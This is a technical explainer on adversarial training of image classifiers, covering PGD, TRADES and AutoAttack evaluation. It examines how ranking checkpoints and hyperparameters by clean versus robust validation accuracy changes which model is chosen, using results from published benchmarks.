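# Choosing hyperparameters and checkpoints for adversarially trained classifiers with clean and adversarial validation accuracy

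## Adversarial training and the choices it leaves open

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Neural networks classify ordinary inputs very accurately but can still fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause errors. Adversarial training, one of the most successful known defences, generates adversarial examples while the network is learning and teaches it to label them correctly. Each combination of training settings produces a different network, and each training run saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different points during the run. Someone has to choose one of these models based on how it performs on both ordinary and adversarial inputs.

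How much the attacker may change is the perturbation budget, ε. Most of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so to the network it is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. A budget of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker move each number by up to 8 levels: a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. All 3,072 numbers can move at once, each in its own direction. To a person, a photograph of a cat altered in this way is still a photograph of a cat, perhaps a little grainy, while the network may now answer "dog". (The fraction appears because software usually rescales pixel values to run from 0 to 1. Some older papers write the same budget as ε = 8.)

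Adversarial training assumes that no perturbation within the budget changes an image's correct label. This is mostly reasonable at 8/255, but *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that attacks on CIFAR-10 can produce "invalid data", images that no longer fit their original label. Its human study had only three participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

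### The objective and one training step

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, y its correct label, δ the perturbation and θ the weights of the network f. The loss L is usually cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed perturbation of an input can cause, and training looks for weights that keep the average of these highest losses small. In practice the average is over a finite training set.

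Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training replaces it with an attack, the inner maximiser. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

The gradient gives, for each of the 3,072 numbers, the direction that raises the loss, and FGSM moves every number the full ε in that direction. This would be the best possible attack if the loss were a straight-line function of the input. It isn't, and projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

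$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(t)}),y)\big)\Big)$$

PGD normally starts from a random point inside the budget. Suppose one colour value starts 3 levels above its original, the step size η is 2 levels, and the gradient keeps pointing upwards. The value goes to 5 levels above, then 7, then 9, which the clipping cuts back to 8. PGD-k is PGD with k such steps.

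In each training step, the program draws a batch of images, often 128, and holds the weights fixed while PGD searches for a perturbation for each image. It adds the perturbations to the images, computes the loss on the altered images and changes the weights a little to reduce that loss, treating the perturbations as constants. By the next time the same image comes up, the weights have changed, and the attack starts afresh. Mądry and colleagues justified this procedure with Danskin's theorem, which implies that updating the weights with the gradient taken at the exact worst perturbation reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem's assumptions do not strictly hold here, since the networks are not differentiable everywhere and PGD only approximates the worst case, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in their experiments.

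PGD training takes more computing time than FGSM training. In *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), training a small network on CIFAR-10 took about 6,950 seconds with PGD and 2,000 with FGSM.

PGD training minimises the loss on the attacked image and nothing else, with δ̂ standing for the perturbation that PGD found:

$$L_{\mathrm{PGD}} = L\big(f_\theta(x+\hat\delta),\,y\big)$$

TRADES, the main alternative, is due to Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the errors a model makes under attack into two groups: inputs it gets wrong anyway, and inputs it gets right but which lie so close to a decision boundary that an allowed perturbation can push them across. The loss has a term for each. In the notation that Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) use in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded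 Adversarial Examples*, it is:

$$L_{\mathrm{TRADES}} = L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,f_\theta(x)\big)$$

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. The second term ignores the correct label and penalises any change of prediction under attack. A larger β pushes the network harder towards stable predictions. (Zhang and colleagues wrote the weight as 1/λ.)

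### Clean and robust accuracy

Training minimises a loss, but people compare finished models by accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a named attack. For n inputs, with δ̂ᵢ now the perturbation that the attack found for input i:

$$A_{\mathrm{clean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i], \qquad A_{\mathrm{rob}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i \text{ and } f(x_i+\hat\delta_i)=y_i]$$

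The quantity one would really like to know is the worst-case accuracy, the share of inputs that keep their correct label under every perturbation in the budget. The three always stand in the same order:

$$A_{\mathrm{worst}} \;\le\; A_{\mathrm{rob}} \;\le\; A_{\mathrm{clean}}$$

The right-hand inequality holds because the attacker may leave the input unchanged. If the model already mislabels the clean image, δ = 0 is a successful attack. Measured accuracies are guaranteed to satisfy the inequality only if the evaluation counts these errors as successful attacks. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, scored only the altered images, and a network trained on FGSM examples was more accurate on those than on clean ones. It had learned to infer the label from the perturbation, which FGSM computes using the true label.

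The left-hand inequality holds because a real attack tries only some of the allowed perturbations. An input that survives may still be misclassified under a perturbation the attack did not try. For example, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% clean accuracy, and with the same weights and perturbation budget, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Each robust accuracy is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy and is hard to interpret unless the attack is also reported.

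For final testing, most researchers now use AutoAttack, introduced by Croce and Hein (2020) in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients. An image counts as correctly labelled only if all four attacks fail on it. On one of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models, the four attacks separately left 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10% of images correctly labelled. Together they left 44.04%, because they did not all succeed on the same images. The originally reported figure was 47.04%.

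AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Lower bounds come from verification, which proves that no allowed perturbation can change the label of a given input. The two bounds can be close. For one model trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein report a proven lower bound of 93.32% and an AutoAttack result of 93.96%. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, provable methods lag well behind adversarial training, and comparisons rely on attacks. Following good evaluation practice helps but doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that the items in its evaluation checklist are "neither necessary nor sufficient".

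Gradient-based attacks can fail because of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are missing, tiny or noisy, whether by design or by accident. The model then looks robust although a better attack would break it, as *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) explains. For example, when a network gives the correct label a probability of almost 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is almost 0. Computer arithmetic rounds it to exactly 0, and PGD has no direction to move in. Croce and Hein made PGD work again on such a model by dividing its raw output scores by a constant, which changes none of the model's decisions. Masking was common in early defences, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found a form of it behind 7 of 9 defences at one leading conference. According to *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022),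 a large drop in accuracy under a stronger attack is a warning sign, since a truly robust model should lose little.

### What someone has to choose

The objective does not specify any of the practical settings. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared the settings used by 21 published methods on CIFAR-10 and found that these settings were highly inconsistent. The table lists the main choices and some values researchers have used.

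| Choice | What it controls | Values in use |
|---|---|---|
| ε in training | Size of the perturbations the network learns from | 8/255 (Gowal and colleagues); random, up to 16/255 (Kurakin and colleagues) |
| Attack steps | Strength of the inner maximiser | 7 (Mądry and colleagues); 10 (Gowal and colleagues) |
| β | Weight of the stability penalty in TRADES | 1 or 6 (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Adversarial share of each batch | How many images the program attacks | All (Mądry and colleagues); 16 of 32 (Kurakin and colleagues) |
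| Learning rate | Size of each weight update | 0.01 to 0.3 (Pang and colleagues' comparison); 0.1 (Pan and Yao) |
| Weight decay | How strongly training pulls weights towards zero | 0.0001 to 0.0005 (Pang and colleagues' comparison); 0.0005 (Pan and Yao) |
| Checkpoint | Which moment of the run to keep | Best PGD-10 validation accuracy (Pan and Yao) |

Some of these choices interact with the attack. Kurakin and colleagues found that a fixed ε in training made networks robust only at that exact ε, so they drew it at random for each image. But they trained with single-step attacks, and Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained networks did as well or better at values of ε below the one used in training, so the problem may come largely from weak inner maximisers. Gowal and colleagues report that training with fewer than 7 attack steps often produces masked gradients unless one takes special care, and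 that using more than 10 brought no significant gain.

Ordinary training settings can have a large effect on robust accuracy. Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different weight decay could reduce it by more than 7 percentage points, as much as many new methods are claimed to add. They caution that their findings may not carry over to other datasets. Practice has since become more uniform, at least in research on fast adversarial training. Pan and Yao use a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0005 and batches of 128, and so does *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026). Shared defaults make published methods easier to compare, but they are not evidence that the same values suit a new dataset or a different network.

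Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that the last checkpoint is often not the most robust, so the choice of checkpoint belongs on the list. Three values of ε, three of β and four of weight decay require 36 training runs, and saving a checkpoint after each of 100 passes through the data gives 3,600 models to choose from. If each run took as long as PGD training in Pan and Yao's benchmark, the whole search would need about 70 hours of GPU time.

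### Three sets of data, and two weights that are easy to confuse

Training data determine each network's weights. Choosing among thousands of trained candidates requires separate validation data. The chosen candidate is then evaluated once, on test data that played no part in training or selection, because chance usually slightly inflates the highest validation score among many candidates.

The training, validation and test sets each have their own attack. Gowal and colleagues trained with PGD-10, chose the checkpoint by PGD-40 accuracy on 1,024 separate validation images, and reported results on the full test set under a mixture of AutoAttack and another strong attack, MultiTargeted. Pan and Yao set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images before training, kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on them, and tested with PGD, AutoAttack and CR Attack. Compute requirements explain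 most of the pattern. The training attack must use little compute because it runs on every image in every pass through the data, while the test attack runs once.

Clean and attacked inputs can receive weights at two separate points in this process. Goodfellow and colleagues' original experiment on MNIST contains both. Their training loss was an even mixture:

$$\tilde J = \alpha\,J(x) + (1-\alpha)\,J\big(x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)\big), \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

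Clean inputs had half the weight in training, but the length of training was chosen using only the error on attacked validation images, because the clean validation error had leveled off and could no longer guide the choice.

Selection can also mix the two, for instance by ranking models on a combined score:

$$S = w\,A_{\mathrm{clean}} + (1-w)\,A_{\mathrm{rob}}$$

Changing the training weight, α or β, requires training the network again. The selection weight w only determines which trained network is chosen, so it can be changed without retraining. The two weights are also on different scales. β multiplies a difference between probabilities, while w multiplies shares of correctly labelled images, so setting β = 6 does not mean that a point of robust accuracy is worth six points of clean accuracy. The TRADES loss cannot rank models trained with different β either, because a larger β raises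 the loss even for the same network.

Changing w, the weight on clean accuracy, can change which of two of Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models is selected, if one treats their published accuracies as validation scores. With β = 1, the model had 87.01% clean accuracy and 44.68% robust accuracy under PGD-20; with β = 5, it had 81.72% and 50.64%. The β = 5 model has the higher weighted score at w = 0.5 (66.18 to 65.85), but the β = 1 model does at w = 0.6 (70.08 to 69.29).

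## What choosing by one accuracy alone gets wrong

With w = 1, the combined score ranks models by clean accuracy alone, and with w = 0, by robust accuracy alone. Ranking by clean accuracy needs no attack on the validation images, and it is how people choose among ordinary classifiers. Some researchers also use it for adversarially trained ones. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) with equal weight on the clean loss and the loss under PGD-20. Each run stopped once clean validation accuracy had gone 7 epochs (passes through the training data) without improving, and Durgule kept the checkpoint where that accuracy was highest.

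Durgule set ε in advance, at 0.1 for one network and 0.2 for another, and used clean accuracy only to choose which checkpoint to keep. Ranking by clean accuracy can do more harm when the search also varies the strength of adversarial training.

### Why a clean ranking favours weak defences

At ε = 0 the attacker can change nothing, so adversarial training is the same as ordinary training. As ε grows, the network has to give the same label throughout a larger region around each training image. According to Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, features that stay stable under large perturbations are less useful for telling similar images apart. Clean accuracy therefore tends to fall as ε rises, and choosing by it alone tends to select the smallest ε in the search, which gives an undefended model if the search includes ε = 0.

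The same argument applies to β and to the share of adversarial examples in each batch, since setting either to zero leaves only the clean loss. A more thorough search doesn't help, because adding weaker settings to the grid only adds less robust models that score well on clean images.

Hou and Liu trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 at five values of ε. They then attacked all five models with a budget of 8/255:

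| ε in training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy at 8/255 | AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 20.50% | 7.12% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 28.68% | 17.95% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 36.57% | 26.78% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 43.10% | 31.29% |

The clean ranking is the exact reverse of the robust ranking. Under PGD-20, the same complete reversal occurs with a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, and with both networks on two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes and somewhat larger images), so the rankings reverse in all six cases. The robust accuracies are low for networks of this kind (the PGD-trained ResNet-18 in Pan and Yao's benchmark reached 44.33% under AutoAttack), so the rankings are better evidence than the accuracy values themselves.

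Models with nearly the same clean accuracy can have very different adversarial accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, an undefended ResNet-18 had 60.40% clean accuracy, and one adversarially trained with a budget of 1/255 had 60.23%. Under an attack with a budget of 2/255, the undefended model had 5.03% accuracy and the adversarially trained model had 47.03%.

Clean accuracy can keep falling at still larger budgets. In *SORA* (2026), raising the training ε from 4/255 to 16/255 lowered it from 87.40% to 61.20% for N-FGSM, which adds random noise to the image before a single gradient step. But when ε rose from 12/255 to 16/255 for MultiGrad, another fast method, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 36.65% to zero, a collapse called catastrophic overfitting, while average clean accuracy rose slightly, from 73.50% to 74.87%. The rise may be chance, since clean accuracy varied by several points between runs,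 but anyone checking only clean accuracy would have missed the collapse.

When Hou and Liu trained TRADES with a penalty weight of 2.0, the model had 81.92% clean accuracy and 41.50% adversarial accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255. With a weight of 0.2, it had 91.49% and 3.31%. Ranking by clean accuracy would put the second model almost ten points ahead, although it has hardly any defence at that budget. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) reports that removing the penalty on changed predictions from a different training objective also raised clean accuracy and sharply lowered robust accuracy. The size of the trade-off depends on the data. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), putting more weight on robustness generally lowered clean accuracy, but the drop was relatively minor on SVHN, a set of photographed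 house numbers.

Weakening the training attack can have the same effect. Pang and colleagues tried cutting the attack short, and in one version clean accuracy rose from 82.52% to 86.52% while AutoAttack accuracy fell from 48.51% to 46.60%. PGD-10 accuracy fell by less than one point.

The evidence on the share of clean examples is more mixed. Hou and Liu varied this share in their Threat Conditional Network, which trains on budgets drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, where a budget of zero gives a clean example. With the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, raising the share of clean examples from a fifth to a third increased clean accuracy from 94.19% to 94.56% and lowered accuracy at 8/255 from 48.27% to 46.63%. A share of half gave 94.91% and 43.71%. Choosing by clean accuracy among the four shares tested would therefore select half, which gains 0.72 points on clean images over a share of a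 fifth but loses 4.56 points under attack.

With the ResNet-18 there was no such conflict, because a clean share of about 43% gave both the best clean accuracy (93.85%) and the best robust accuracy (45.16%). On CIFAR-100, choosing by clean accuracy lowered robust accuracy by about 0.2 points with the smaller network and 1.1 with the larger. These are single figures without any measure of spread, so the smaller differences could easily be noise.

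This experiment may also understate the conflict. The Threat Conditional Network receives the attack budget as an extra input, and in these tests that input matched the actual attack, so the network could adjust separately to clean and attacked images. In practice, the attacker's budget is unknown, and an ordinary network has to handle both kinds of image with the same settings. When Hou and Liu held the input at 8/255 throughout, the ResNet-18's clean accuracy fell from 93.85% to 87.44%.

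### How often the two rankings disagree

These experiments vary one setting at a time. The FastAT Benchmark (Pan and Yao, April 2026) can be used to compare the two rankings across whole training methods. It covers 21 methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on Tiny-ImageNet, most of them fast methods that take a single gradient step. On each dataset, all methods use the same network (a ResNet-18, or a close variant for Tiny-ImageNet), train for 100 epochs without extra data, and run with three random seeds.

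One way to compare the rankings is to take every pair of methods and ask whether the one with higher clean accuracy also has higher AutoAttack accuracy. Counting the pairs in Pan and Yao's results gives the last column of this table:

| Dataset | Method with the highest clean accuracy | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Rank on AutoAttack | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
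| CIFAR-10 | PGD training | 85.35% | 44.33% | 17th of 21 | 72 of 210 |
| CIFAR-100 | SSAT | 66.79% | 18.83% | 19th of 21 | 95 of 210 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SSAT | 59.82% | 11.94% | 17th of 20 | 93 of 190 |

Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs. The clean ranking disagrees on 49% of pairs on Tiny-ImageNet, 45% on CIFAR-100, and 34% on CIFAR-10, so it does noticeably better than an unrelated ranking only on CIFAR-10.

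The rankings disagree mostly about the methods with the highest clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, 59 of the 72 disagreements involve at least one of the top five. Without those five, the rankings disagree on only 13 of the remaining 120 pairs. The same exclusion leaves disagreements on 28 of 120 pairs on CIFAR-100 and 23 of 105 on Tiny-ImageNet. So clean accuracy is fairly good at separating poor methods from decent ones, but it is unreliable among the methods it ranks highest, and choosing by clean accuracy always selects one of those.

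Choosing by one accuracy alone can sacrifice far more of the other than it gains. On CIFAR-10, plain PGD training beat a single-step method called GAT by 0.25 points of clean accuracy but trailed it by 4.82 points under AutoAttack. The most robust entry was PGD training with weight averaging, which uses a running average of the weights from successive training steps. It had 82.36% clean accuracy and 50.49% under AutoAttack, which is 3 points lower on clean images than plain PGD training and 6 points higher under attack.

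On CIFAR-10, GAT ranked 2nd on clean accuracy and 8th of 21 under AutoAttack, so high clean accuracy does not prove that a defence is weak. Pan and Yao overstate the pattern when they describe SSAT, GAT and FGSM-PCO as combining the highest clean accuracies with some of the lowest AutoAttack accuracies on all three datasets.

The pair counts are a rough guide to what would happen in a real search. They compare different training methods, whereas a search usually varies the settings of one. They also count differences of a few hundredths of a point the same as larger ones, and a few methods, especially ELLE, varied widely between seeds. But Pan and Yao had already picked each run's checkpoint by its accuracy under PGD-10. Choosing the checkpoint by clean accuracy instead could have made the winners even less robust.

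### Where clean accuracy does carry information

Clean accuracy is much more useful when every candidate trains against the same attack and only the architecture differs. The best evidence comes from Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*. They trained 6,466 small network designs with PGD-7 at ε = 8/255, using one set of training settings and three seeds. On CIFAR-10, the Spearman correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD-20 was 0.985. (This coefficient compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical.)

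Wu and colleagues also simulated searches that could look up the accuracy of only 150 designs. The most successful procedure found designs with 47.8% robust accuracy on average when it searched by clean accuracy, and 48.1% when it searched by PGD accuracy. The highest average robust accuracy of any design in the collection was 48.2%. With the two other procedures, searching by clean accuracy instead of PGD accuracy lowered robust accuracy by 0.1 and 0.2 points. For this kind of choice, ranking by clean accuracy is a nearly adequate substitute for ranking by PGD accuracy, and it takes less compute.

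A likely explanation is that some designs learn better than others, which helps on both clean and attacked images. Pang and colleagues saw something similar on a much smaller scale. Among hand-made architectures with comparable numbers of parameters, DenseNet had the highest clean and PGD-10 accuracy.

A collection that ranges from very poor designs to very good ones will show a high correlation even if the ordering at the top is unreliable, and Wu and colleagues find weaker agreement among the best designs. In an earlier search over 9,360 designs, *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) also found a strong correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM, but designs with more than 85% clean accuracy spanned 22 points of accuracy under attack. Most were closer together than that range suggests (the standard deviation was 2.6 points), and those networks had trained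 for only 10 epochs.

The agreement also depends on adversarial training. Wu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.322 between clean and PGD accuracy in an earlier set of results for the same family of designs after ordinary training. The agreement does not extend from architectures to training settings either. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, for example, changing the weight decay changed robust accuracy by about 7 points but hardly changed clean accuracy.

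Clean accuracy can show that the training budget ε is too large. Ahn, in *Class-wise Training Dynamics and Fairness in Adversarially Robust Models*, a student paper from Brown University, trained a small network on CIFAR-100 with budgets from 1/255 to 16/255 and tested every model at 8/255. Clean accuracy fell steadily as the training budget grew. Robust accuracy rose until the budget reached 8/255, then levelled off or, with TRADES, declined. Above 8/255, choosing the model with higher clean accuracy would have been right, or at least harmless.

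Ahn concludes more broadly that how well a network learns in clean training predicts how robust it will be, but the evidence for this compares classes. Chairs were easy to learn and stayed easy to recognise under attack, while foxes were hard to learn and stayed below 5% robust accuracy at every training budget. This may help predict which classes will be vulnerable, but it does not help in choosing between two models. Among the eight adversarially trained models that Ahn compared, the one with the highest clean accuracy (60.4%) had the second-lowest robust accuracy (16.3%), and the most robust (24.3%) had 47.8% clean accuracy. These results all come from one small network on one dataset.

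### What ranking by robust accuracy alone costs

Choosing by robust accuracy alone guarantees a minimum clean accuracy, because clean accuracy is always at least as high as robust accuracy. A clean accuracy of 95% guarantees nothing about robustness, as the undefended models show. But ranking by robust accuracy ignores differences in clean accuracy above that minimum, so it can give up many points of clean accuracy for a robust advantage that may not be real.

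In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-100 results, the single-step method LIET had the highest PGD-10 accuracy, at 32.64%, against 32.31% for PGD training with weight averaging. This difference is smaller than the standard deviation of LIET's results across seeds (0.53 points). LIET's clean accuracy was only 50.47%, compared with 57.62% for PGD training with weight averaging. Someone choosing by PGD-10 accuracy alone would thus have given up 7 points of clean accuracy for a third of a point that might be chance. Under AutoAttack, LIET scored lower than PGD training with weight averaging, at 26.64% against 26.90%. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET came first under AutoAttack by 0.11 points, but its clean accuracy was 3.27 points lower.

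Choosing the model with the highest accuracy under one large perturbation budget can also sacrifice robustness to smaller perturbations. In Hou and Liu's CIFAR-10 experiment, the ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 was the most accurate of the five under an 8/255 attack. Under a 1/255 attack, however, its accuracy was 80.27%, compared with 86.80% for the one trained at 1/255. If most inputs will be unaltered or only slightly altered, the model with the highest accuracy against the strongest attack is probably the wrong choice.

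To see how much clean accuracy is at stake overall, one needs to know what the same network would have achieved without adversarial training. Papers on robustness rarely report this. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, worked it out for models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests robust models with AutoAttack. Of the 186 models, 90 had a published accuracy for an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture:

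| Dataset and attack budget | Models | Mean change in clean accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 41 | −7.92 points | −15.76 to −2.18 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 in total (Euclidean length of the change) | 9 | −4.04 points | −6.95 to −0.84 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 10 | −13.96 points | −21.52 to −6.90 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | −8.52 points | −20.51 to +0.39 |

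ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, usually with 1,000 classes. For most of the other models, Bunzel used a related architecture as a stand-in, which can affect the results. On CIFAR-100, including the stand-ins increases the mean loss to 17.47 points. The exact matches are safer, but they are not controlled experiments, because the ordinary accuracies come from published papers and public code, with training recipes that may differ from those of the robust models. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models in the 8/255 groups also trained on extra data, which probably makes the loss look smaller.

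These losses come from adversarial training as researchers practise it, and ranking by robust accuracy does not cause all of them. On the leaderboard, the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 averaged 93.65% clean accuracy, compared with 87.49% for all 98 models in that group. Larger networks and more training data can improve both accuracies, so when candidates differ in network size or training data, the most robust ones may also be among the most accurate on clean images. When all candidates use the same network and data, as in the FastAT Benchmark, there is again a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

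Bunzel argues that anyone deciding whether to use a robust model needs the ordinary model's accuracy as a reference. A clean accuracy of 84% might be 2 points below the ordinary model's, which could be acceptable in exchange for protection, or 10 points below, which could make the model unusable. In a hyperparameter search, one extra run at ε = 0 gives this reference for the exact network and training recipe in use, as long as nobody then treats the undefended model as a candidate.

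## Attacking the validation set with the training attack

Comparing candidates on both accuracies requires measuring each one's robust accuracy on images it has not trained on. Most researchers do this by running the attack from their training code, or a somewhat longer version of it, on the validation images.

The practice goes back to the paper that introduced FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks (whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums) on MNIST, with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Adding adversarial training to an existing design with 240 units per layer reduced its error on clean test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. They then enlarged the layers to 1,600 units. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%.

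In the earlier maxout work, training ended once the clean validation error had gone 100 epochs without falling. With adversarial training, that error was almost flat, so Goodfellow and colleagues chose the number of epochs by the error on attacked validation images, which was still changing. They then retrained on all 60,000 training images. Of five networks trained with different random seeds, four had a clean test error of 0.77% and one had 0.83%. Under FGSM the error was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network without adversarial training.

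The experiment does not show how much the new stopping rule contributed, because the network was also larger and the paper gives no result for that network stopped on clean error. The adversarial error was probably more informative because it had more room to change from one epoch to the next. The network got about 18 in 100 digits wrong under attack, but fewer than 1 in 100 clean digits.

Researchers still work in much the same way. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) set aside 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, generated PGD examples from them in every epoch, and stopped training early based on the results. They ran AutoAttack only on the finished models.

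### Why use the training attack

Robust validation accuracy estimates, on new images, roughly what adversarial training is trying to improve. Suppose the loss were simply 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. The adversarial risk, which is the average worst-case loss, would then be, on m validation images:

$$R_{\mathrm{val}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_j+\delta)\neq y_j\big] \;=\; 1-A_{\mathrm{worst}} \;\ge\; 1-A_{\mathrm{rob}}$$

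If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the model with the highest worst-case accuracy also has the lowest adversarial risk. Gowal and colleagues rely on this when they keep the weights with the highest robust validation accuracy and describe them as having the lowest adversarial risk. The match is only approximate, because PGD misses some of the perturbations that would cause errors, and training minimises cross-entropy rather than the 0-1 loss, which gives no useful gradient.

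Using the same attack on training and validation images also makes the two accuracies easier to compare. If a network has 70% robust accuracy on training images and 50% on validation images under the same attack, the gap is mostly due to the network doing worse on new images. If the validation attack were stronger, it would account for some of the gap.

Not every method has a training attack that suits this purpose. The inner maximiser in TRADES does not use the correct label, whereas robust accuracy depends on it. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, trained TRADES with its own inner maximiser but chose its checkpoint by PGD-20 accuracy, as they did for every other method. One method that Brooks and colleagues studied generates no adversarial examples in training. It uses gradients to estimate each image's distance from the decision boundary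 and tries to increase that distance. For such a method, PGD on the validation images is a check separate from training.

The training attack is also convenient. The training code already contains a function that takes a model, images and labels and returns perturbed images, and the validation code can call it on the validation set. This takes little compute, at least compared with PGD training.

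A further reason is to keep the test attack out of the choice. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, picked each run's checkpoint by its accuracy under PGD-10, their training attack. They explain that this isolates the whole training process from the attacks used in the final test. One of their CIFAR-100 results shows why that matters. Adding their method to MART, a relative of TRADES, raised PGD-10 accuracy from 30.60% to 41.78%, but it raised AutoAttack accuracy only from 25.00% to 27.44%. Without a test attack of a different kind, the improvement would have looked more than four times as large. (The isolation is incomplete, because they also report test accuracy under PGD-10 itself and under PGD-100, a longer version of the same attack.)

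This reason is strongest when the aim is to compare training methods. Someone who just wants the most robust model could reasonably choose by AutoAttack accuracy on validation images, since AutoAttack usually comes closer to the worst case. Separate test images would still give a fair estimate of the chosen model's AutoAttack accuracy, but there would be less evidence about how the model handles attacks that weren't used to choose it.

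### The procedure

For each checkpoint, the evaluation goes as follows:

1. Load the weights and keep them fixed. If the training run also keeps a running average of the weights, evaluate the version that would actually go into use.
2. Put batch normalisation in evaluation mode. Batch normalisation layers rescale the signals inside a network using a mean and a variance. In training mode these come from the current batch, so the label for one image can depend on which other images are in its batch. In evaluation mode the layers use averages saved during training.
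3. Record which validation images the network labels correctly without any attack. Use the images as they are, without the random crops and flips that training usually adds.
4. Attack every image from a new random starting point, using this checkpoint's own gradients. The gradients change the pixels and leave the weights alone.
5. Count an image towards robust accuracy only if the network labels it correctly both with and without the perturbation. Save the two accuracies and discard the perturbed images.

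Suppose a checkpoint correctly labels 820 of 1,000 clean images and 505 of their attacked versions, but 3 of those 505 were mislabeled before the attack. Its clean accuracy is 82.0%, and its robust accuracy, which excludes those 3, is 50.2%. Because both numbers come from the same images, the difference of 31.8 points is exactly the share of images whose labels the attack changed from right to wrong.

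Batch normalisation can invalidate an evaluation of averaged weights, because the saved means and variances may belong to the ordinary weights or to an earlier point in training. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found that averaged weights with out-of-date statistics did no better than guessing, but were robust once Pan recomputed the statistics on 4,096 training images. An error this large is easy to notice because clean accuracy collapses too, but a smaller mismatch could be mistaken for a real difference between checkpoints.

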